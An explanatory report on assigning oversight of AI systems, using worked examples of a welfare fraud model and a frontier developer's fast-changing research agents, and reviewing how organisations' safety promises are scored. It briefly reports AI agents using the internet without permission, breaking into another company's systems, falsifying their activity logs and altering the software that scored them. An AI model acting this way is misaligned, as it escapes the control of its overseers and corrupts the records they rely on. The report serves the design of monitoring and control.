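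Other systems' flags may be right more often. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI review in American food aid, assumes that 80% of flags are right. But the simulated system looks for documents, entries and calculations that don't agree, which a reviewer can confirm directly, and predicting who is lying is harder. For the fraud model to reach 80%, its wrong flags would have to fall from 4,900 to 400, or about 0.4% of honest claims. The office should therefore ask its supplier what share of flags would be right among the office's own claimants, rather than rely on a general accuracy figure.

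### Why appeals can't carry the load

The office could stop every flagged payment and leave it to claimants to appeal. Experience in American health insurance suggests few would. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that patients appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied claims and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Someone who has lost her rent money has more reason to appeal than someone disputing a medical bill, so the table also includes two more hopeful assumptions.

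| Share of the 4,900 who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | People who get their money back | People who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 17 | 4,883 |
| 20% | 80% | 784 | 4,116 |
| 50% | 90% | 2,205 | 2,695 |

Even on the most optimistic assumption, more than half of the honest people lose their payments. If all 4,900 appealed, a tribunal hearing ten cases a day would need 490 working days, or about two years.

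*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes a lawsuit over Missouri's food-aid call centre. Nearly half of the state's denials were because applicants hadn't completed a required interview, and some plaintiffs had rung ten to twenty times without reaching anyone. Callers who gave up rang again later, which made the queue longer. The judge ruled that the state had violated due process. The paper also cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that appeals uncover only a small fraction of an agency's errors, so an agency has to monitor its whole system to be fair.

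An agency may also prefer not to hear appeals. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists ways organisations resist people who challenge their AI systems, including playing down the harm, delaying, and restricting how people can object.

### Dividing the work in the benefits case

Before the model is used, the city auditor should choose and pay an outside assessor to test it on old claims whose outcomes are known. The assessor should report the results for each group of claimants as well as overall.

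A system used by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows why the breakdown matters. It uses machine learning to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reported that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. But it flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 about 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were right only 58% as often. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

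DWP concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model while retraining it. That may well be right, since flagged claimants whom staff then cleared typically waited only one extra day. But the department was judging its own tool. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an outside body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked into possible discrimination by nationality and decided to take no further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

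After the tests, the city council, which is the legislature here, should decide how suspicious a claim must look before the model flags it. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 60% of fraud and wrongly flag 1% of honest claims. The office would catch 1,200 fraudsters instead of 1,600, and flag 980 honest people instead of 4,900. With the looser threshold, the office would flag nearly ten more honest people for each extra fraudster it caught (3,920 ÷ 400), and the council has to decide whether that is acceptable.

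The office shouldn't make this choice alone, because it bears none of the harm when it accuses the wrong person. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less. Real officials face the same pressure, but they also have consciences and reputations, so they won't necessarily all act this way.

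Caseworkers should check every flag before any payment stops. Two caseworkers could handle this, because there are about 26 flags per working day and, at 20 minutes each, they take just under nine hours. The caseworkers shouldn't see the model's score. DWP doesn't tell its staff the score or even that the model referred the case, and it mixes in randomly chosen cases, which also show how much fraud the model misses.

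If the caseworkers clear 90% of the honest people and mistakenly clear 10% of the fraudsters, the office will stop payments to 1,440 fraudsters and 490 honest people. So even after the checks, about a quarter of the people whose payments are stopped will be honest. A tribunal could hear all 490 of their cases in ten weeks, but many of them will never appeal.

For that reason, an ombudsman should re-examine a random sample of stopped payments every month without waiting for complaints. American unemployment insurance offers a precedent. *A State of Improper Denial* (2025), from the workers' advocacy group NELP, explains how to use Labor Department data on each state's rate of improper denials, their causes and who was responsible for them. A sample of 100 stopped payments is enough to tell whether caseworkers are doing their job well, in which case about 25 will have been wrongly stopped,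 or accepting every flag, in which case about 75 will have been.

Most ombudsmen can't order anyone to stop using a model, so the council should decide in advance what finding would trigger a consequence. It could require the head of the office to switch the model off if the ombudsman finds more than 35 wrong stops in 100. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply in December 2027, an office in the EU would also have a legal duty to suspend such a system when it had reason to think the system was dangerous. Reed and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, unlike most of the Act's other duties on organisations that use these systems.

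Courts should decide whether the system is lawful and hear disputes that the tribunal can't settle. Their rulings can be narrow, and *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) found that the ruling against SyRI had limited immediate effects. A settlement can achieve more. In 2017, Idaho agreed to replace a tool that set disabled people's care budgets and to improve their appeal rights.

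Access to evidence seems to help challengers. Among 13 of the benefits cases in *Beyond Explanation* (2026), challengers achieved a result in all seven with full access and in two of the six with partial access. The other four partial-access cases were unresolved. The classification is debatable, since it counts SyRI as full access although the Dutch state kept much of how the system worked secret. Still, the office's contract with its supplier should let a court see the model, its test results and its logs.

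Each row of the plan below ends with the person who must answer for inaction. The British government's public record of the advances system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, similarly has entries for the team that owns the model and for a "senior responsible owner", so a journalist or claimant can find out whom to ask. The plan's time limits are suggestions.

| Event | Who sees it? | Who judges? | Who can stop it? | Within what time? | Who answers for failing to act? |
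|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal to use the model** | Outside assessor, from tests on old claims | Council | Council, by refusing permission | Before purchase, then every two years | Chair of the council committee |
| **A flagged claim** | Caseworker, from the whole file | Caseworker | Caseworker, by clearing the flag | Two working days, while payments continue | Caseworkers' manager |
| **Too many wrong stops** | Ombudsman, from 100 random cases a month | Ombudsman | Head of the office | One working day after the finding | Head of the office, to the council |
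| **A disputed decision** | Claimant and tribunal | Tribunal | Tribunal, by restoring the payment | 30 days | Head of the tribunal for delay; head of the office for not paying |
| **Doubt that the system is lawful** | Claimants' lawyers and campaigners | Court | Court, by suspending the model | 14 days for a temporary order | Head of the office, for ignoring the order |

### A developer that changes its agents every 14 days

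Suppose a frontier developer uses AI agents in its own research and replaces them with a new version every 14 days. A thorough outside review takes 45 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Version 1 starts work and the review begins |
| 14 | Version 2 replaces it |
| 28 | Version 3 replaces version 2 |
| 42 | Version 4 replaces version 3 |
| 45 | The assessor delivers a verdict on version 1 |

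By the time the verdict arrives, the developer has deployed three newer versions and hasn't used version 1 for 31 days. With more assessors, four teams working in parallel could review every version, but each verdict would still come 31 days after that version was replaced. If each version had to wait for its review before deployment, and reviews ran one at a time, the developer could make only 8 updates a year instead of 26. Even a ten-day review would be too slow for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two days in July 2026.

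The developer's staff therefore have to lead. Any on-call engineer should be able to halt the agents without asking permission, and the agents should shut down automatically if nobody answers an alert. Restarting them should require approval from two people, at least one from outside the team that runs the agents. Under these rules, OpenAI's on-call staff would have halted the test when the alert came on 27 June, and someone outside the team would have had to approve restarting it. That person might have approved it anyway, but the company would have had a record of who approved it and why.

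Staff also need a senior person to back them when a stop becomes expensive, and many developers don't appear to have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on the safety procedures they had documented. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented such a post. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee on risk. Some companies may have undocumented arrangements, but outsiders can't hold them to those.

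### What the outside assessor should check instead

The assessor should spend the 45 days on things that stay the same from one version to the next:

- **Monitoring.** The assessor picks machines at random from the company's computing bills and asks for the monitoring logs of each. A list of monitored systems would leave out the ones that everyone forgot.
- **Stop authority.** The assessor stages an alert without warning and times how long staff take to halt the agents.
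- **Past alerts.** The assessor reads a sample of old alerts to see who decided what, and how quickly.
- **Technical limits.** The assessor tries to reach the internet from inside the agents' environment. Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation must restrict by technical means what an autonomous system can do.

Monitoring deserves the most attention because a company may have reasons to neglect it. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring creates evidence against the company, while a company that monitors little can plausibly say it didn't know about a problem. An assessor can start with a document that many developers should already have. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to record who is responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the assessment's results to the board.

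A private firm could do all this, as long as someone oversees it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an independent body that would inspect auditors and could take away their credentials.

### Which decisions should wait

Most updates can go ahead without an outside verdict, but some changes are too dangerous or too hard to reverse. The developer should wait for a verdict before it first uses a much more capable model internally, gives agents access to the internet or to customers' systems, lets agents alter their own monitoring, or releases a model to the public. Caputo proposes a similar rule for government agencies, a "material-model-change trigger" that would require a new procedure when an update to an AI system amounts to changing the rule the agency applies. If three of the developer's 26 updates a year were of this kind, each would wait 45 days while the previous version stayed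 in use, and the other 23 could go ahead on time.

Small changes add up, however, so the rule should compare each version with the last one the assessor reviewed. Suppose each version scores 5% higher than the one before on a test of some dangerous ability, and the developer has to wait after a rise of 20%. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it will never have to wait, whereas comparing with the last reviewed version will make it wait at the fourth update (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

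Someone outside the company must also be able to act if the company ignores its own rules. The plan below gives that power to a regulator, but few regulators clearly have it today. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers internal tests, and California's SB 53 leaves the decision to the developer. Until a legislature grants that power, the assessor can only publish its findings, and only if its contract allows it.

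| Event | Who sees it? | Who judges? | Who can stop it? | Within what time? | Who answers for failing to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents leave their permitted environment** | On-call staff, through automatic alerts | On-call engineer | Any on-call engineer, or an automatic cut-off | 15 minutes | Head of security |
| **Staff see behaviour they can't explain** | Any employee | Incident lead, who receives reports from every team | Incident lead | 24 hours | Chief risk officer |
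| **Restart after a serious stop** | Risk staff and the assessor, from full logs | Chief risk officer and a second approver | Board safety committee, by refusing | The agents stay off until both approve in writing | Chief executive |
| **Major change** | Outside assessor | Regulator, using the assessor's report | Regulator | 45 days, while the change waits | Chief executive for going ahead early; head of the regulator for delay |
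| **The company breaks its stop rule** | Assessor or a whistleblower | Regulator | Regulator | 24 hours to report, 72 hours to decide | Head of the regulator, to the legislature |

Under the 15-minute rule, false alarms interrupt the agents' work. If there are three false alarms a week and each one idles the agents for four hours, the developer loses 12 of the week's 168 hours, or about 7% of the agents' working time. Managers will be tempted to make the alerts less sensitive, and they may sometimes be right to. But if the alerts never sound, the stop rule never takes effect, so the developer should have to tell the assessor about every change to the alert settings the same day.

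## Testing whether an oversight arrangement works

The plans for the benefits office and the frontier developer could both be written down and change nothing. The ombudsman might never draw the monthly sample, and the engineer on call might not know that she may halt the agents. An organisation chart would not show either failure, so anyone judging an arrangement has to ask for evidence that people have used it.

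### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a quick test. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to state publicly who inside it can say no, who outside it checks its decisions, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An answer counts only if it contains:

- the name of the person who owns the decision (a committee doesn't count)
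- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will do so
- a number that an outsider could measure, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or else an admission that neither has happened

A good answer from the benefits office would name the claims manager and state that she has had the authority to switch off the fraud model since 3 March. It would add that staff challenged 40 decisions about the model last year and the office changed 12 of them, and that the claims manager switched the model off within two hours in a drill on 12 May while the city auditor watched. An answer such as "A senior committee keeps the fraud model under regular review" would give none of this information.

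An arrangement can pass this test and still be weak. The claims manager may control only one of the office's five models, or the head of the office may reverse her decision the next morning. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also ask who can override each power, who hears about the override, and who can dismiss the overseer.

Nobody has shown that organisations which pass these tests oversee AI better. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer fifty older institutions as precedents, from football referees to bank capital rules, but they chose these to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from the list how often such devices fail. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Still, the questions are easy to ask, and an organisation that can't answer them has probably not settled who is in charge.

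### Two clocks for building and checking

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish two durations for each new generation of models. Build time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Check time is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

"Review debt", Rosenbacke and colleagues' term for the serious questions about one generation of a model that remain open when work on the next begins, is a more useful measure than the ratio of development time to review time. No ratio is safe in itself, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Suppose a developer takes 100 days to build each model and outsiders take 40 days to review it. That ratio looks comfortable, but if each review raises ten serious questions and leaves four open, the developer starts its sixth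 generation with 20 unanswered questions about the first five. Developers should therefore publish in advance which questions they must settle before starting the next generation.

A developer can make both durations look better by starting to time the build late or by narrowing the review, so an outsider should do the timing and keep the raw logs it is based on. The time between the first sign of a problem and someone understanding it is also worth recording. At OpenAI, this took about two months.

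### Grading accountability from strong to failing

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a more formal method, grading six arrangements on several dimensions. The accountability grade depends on whether Bovens's three stages (information, debate and judgement) work in practice.

| Grade | What it requires | Arrangements with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | All three work, with an independent overseer that has enforced its decisions | FDA regulation of AI medical devices; international nuclear inspections |
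| **Adequate** | All three exist, with limited gaps | The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models |
| **Strained** | At least one is badly impaired, for instance because information comes from self-reports | The EU AI Act; tools that score defendants in US courts |
| **Failing** | At least one is missing | Frontier developers' voluntary commitments |

The FDA earned its grade because it publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm, explains itself to advisory committees and Congress, and can recall a device. Rost concedes that another rater might choose "adequate", because the agency relies heavily on manufacturers' reports once a device is on sale.

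By the same criteria, California's SB 53 would be "strained", because the state relies mainly on developers' own reports and its fines are small for the largest companies. The law also does not require developers to defend their safety frameworks at a regular hearing. A stricter rater might treat the lack of a hearing as a missing stage and call the law "failing". An annual outside audit like the one in Illinois would give the state better information, but developers would still not have to defend their choices to anyone.

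The grades are the judgement of one person, Rost, who runs an institute that studies AI governance. They also reflect how an arrangement is designed more than how well it works. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration would probably have scored well before the 737 MAX crashes, since it could demand evidence from Boeing and ground its planes.

Britain's "adequate" grade seems to describe how well the AI Security Institute answers to Parliament, not how well developers answer to the Institute. The Institute publishes reports and answers Parliament's questions, but it can't make a developer change anything, and Rost marks it "failing" on a separate measure of power to correct AI systems. Anyone using the rubric should therefore first write down who must account to whom.

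### Have AI companies kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines promises that 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple made a year later. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores each company on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

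A company that kept a promise quietly would score the same as one that broke it, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, because publishing the details could help a thief. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower figure fits its other results.)

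Some scores are too generous. Companies whose models produce no audio or images still received all four points for labelling AI-made audio and images, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. The commitments were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their 480 judgements. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

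*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores what twelve companies' published frameworks promise, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so stronger promises are feasible. For major steps like pausing development, most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider", which a company can hardly violate. The scorers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that ranked third.

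The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July, is the newest and broadest scoring. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. It also notes that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

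| | Wang and colleagues: White House promises | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute: overall safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | C |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 77% | 20% | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| **All companies** | 13% to 83% | 8% to 34% | C+ to F |

Anthropic's 34% score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Index urges Anthropic to restore the commitment to pausing that the new policy weakened. The two newer scorings also rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently, because one covers only the frameworks, where Meta makes more explicit commitments, while the other also counts research and testing.

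Mistral, which came last in the Index, complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It argued that customers can then build in the controls they need. Such a penalty may explain part of Mistral's score, but a company that publishes its weights can also publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one in 2024 and still hasn't published it.

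Axios also notes that the Institute campaigns for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. On two of the 37 indicators, companies get credit for answering the Institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, though a company could oversee its models well without doing either.

A more serious limit is that all three scorings depend largely on what companies disclose. The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the reviewers could not have known this. Such scores are useful for finding missing promises and weak wording, but they can't replace an inspection.

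### Signs of failure in the records

An inspector with access to internal records can look for more direct evidence. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that oversight is failing.

| Sign | How it shows in the records | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Warnings logged after the decision** | The warning has a later timestamp than the approval | Staff objected in a meeting and wrote it up afterwards |
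| **Growing access exceptions** | The assessor can reach a smaller share of systems, files or staff each quarter | New systems hold material that really is secret |
| **Findings with no change** | The same fault returns in report after report, or someone closes it as "risk accepted" without giving a name | The repair takes longer than the gap between reports |
| **An overseer dismissed after dissent** | A dismissal or lapsed contract soon follows a critical report, and the successor has a narrower job | Misconduct, or a contract that was due to end |
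| **A limit that moves** | Someone raises or deletes a danger threshold as a model approaches it | A better test has replaced a poor one |

The inspector should ask for the original timestamps and earlier versions of documents, because a tidy summary can hide all five signs. A log of warnings is of little use if staff filled it in after the decision, too late for the warnings to affect it. The inspector should also check access exceptions as a percentage as well as a count. If an assessor can't examine 3 of 60 systems in January and 12 of 80 in December, the share it can't examine has risen from 5% to 15%, even though it can examine more systems than before.

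xAI provides an example of a limit that moved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recounts that the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. The company may have had a good reason, but outsiders can't tell without a record of who made the change and why.

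Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the AI agents in OpenAI's July tests falsified their activity logs and altered the software that scored them. An inspector of AI agents should therefore rely only on logs that a separate system writes and the agents can't edit.

### Why a count of stops misleads

How often an overseer stops something is an ambiguous measure of how well it works. An overseer that stops nothing may be watching a safe system, or may be too timid to intervene. A high count can come from alert staff or from careless work that creates too many dangers.

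The number of dangerous tests a developer halts doesn't show how well its oversight works unless we also know how many dangerous tests there were, and in practice nobody does. If two developers each halt nine in a year, but one started ten and the other a hundred, the first caught 90% and the second 9%. A lack of recorded problems can also mislead when nobody is looking for them, as happened with New York's Local Law 144.

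Drills solve part of this problem because the assessor knows how many dangers it staged. Staff who halt all 20 unannounced drills could still be missing up to one real danger in seven (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), if they treat drills like real events. The assessor should also include harmless events, since staff who halt everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary. If staff challenged 40 decisions and none changed, the challenges may be a formality. Managers could inflate this number too, by encouraging trivial objections and accepting them, so someone outside the team should read a sample of the challenges and judge whether they mattered.

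### When to reassign oversight

After an incident, the remedy depends on why the overseer failed. An overseer that couldn't see the problem needs better access. One that saw it but lacked the power to act needs that power, or should hand the job to a body that has it. One that had the evidence and authority to act but waited, as the Federal Aviation Administration did after the first 737 MAX crash, has the weakest case for keeping the job.

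When oversight fails, people can disagree about whether the overseer lacked powers or didn't use them. The Swiss bank supervisor FINMA blamed its handling of Credit Suisse partly on weak powers, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that it had broad powers and never used the strongest one. An inquiry should settle that question before anyone changes the law, because new powers won't help an overseer that is reluctant to use them.

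A large increase in a system's capabilities can make an oversight assignment obsolete even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an update lets the fraud model stop payments itself instead of only flagging claims. The harm would then happen before a caseworker sees the file, so her check could no longer prevent it. The council should vote again before the office installs the update.

A change of ownership matters when it changes who profits or who can dismiss the overseer. If the company that sells the fraud model buys the firm that tests it, the office needs a new tester, even if the same people would still do the testing.

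New laws can also move the final decision to another body. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. If it passed, a developer's board committee could still refuse a release but could no longer authorise one alone. The developer would also have to decide who submits its evidence to the regulator and who is accountable for any omissions.
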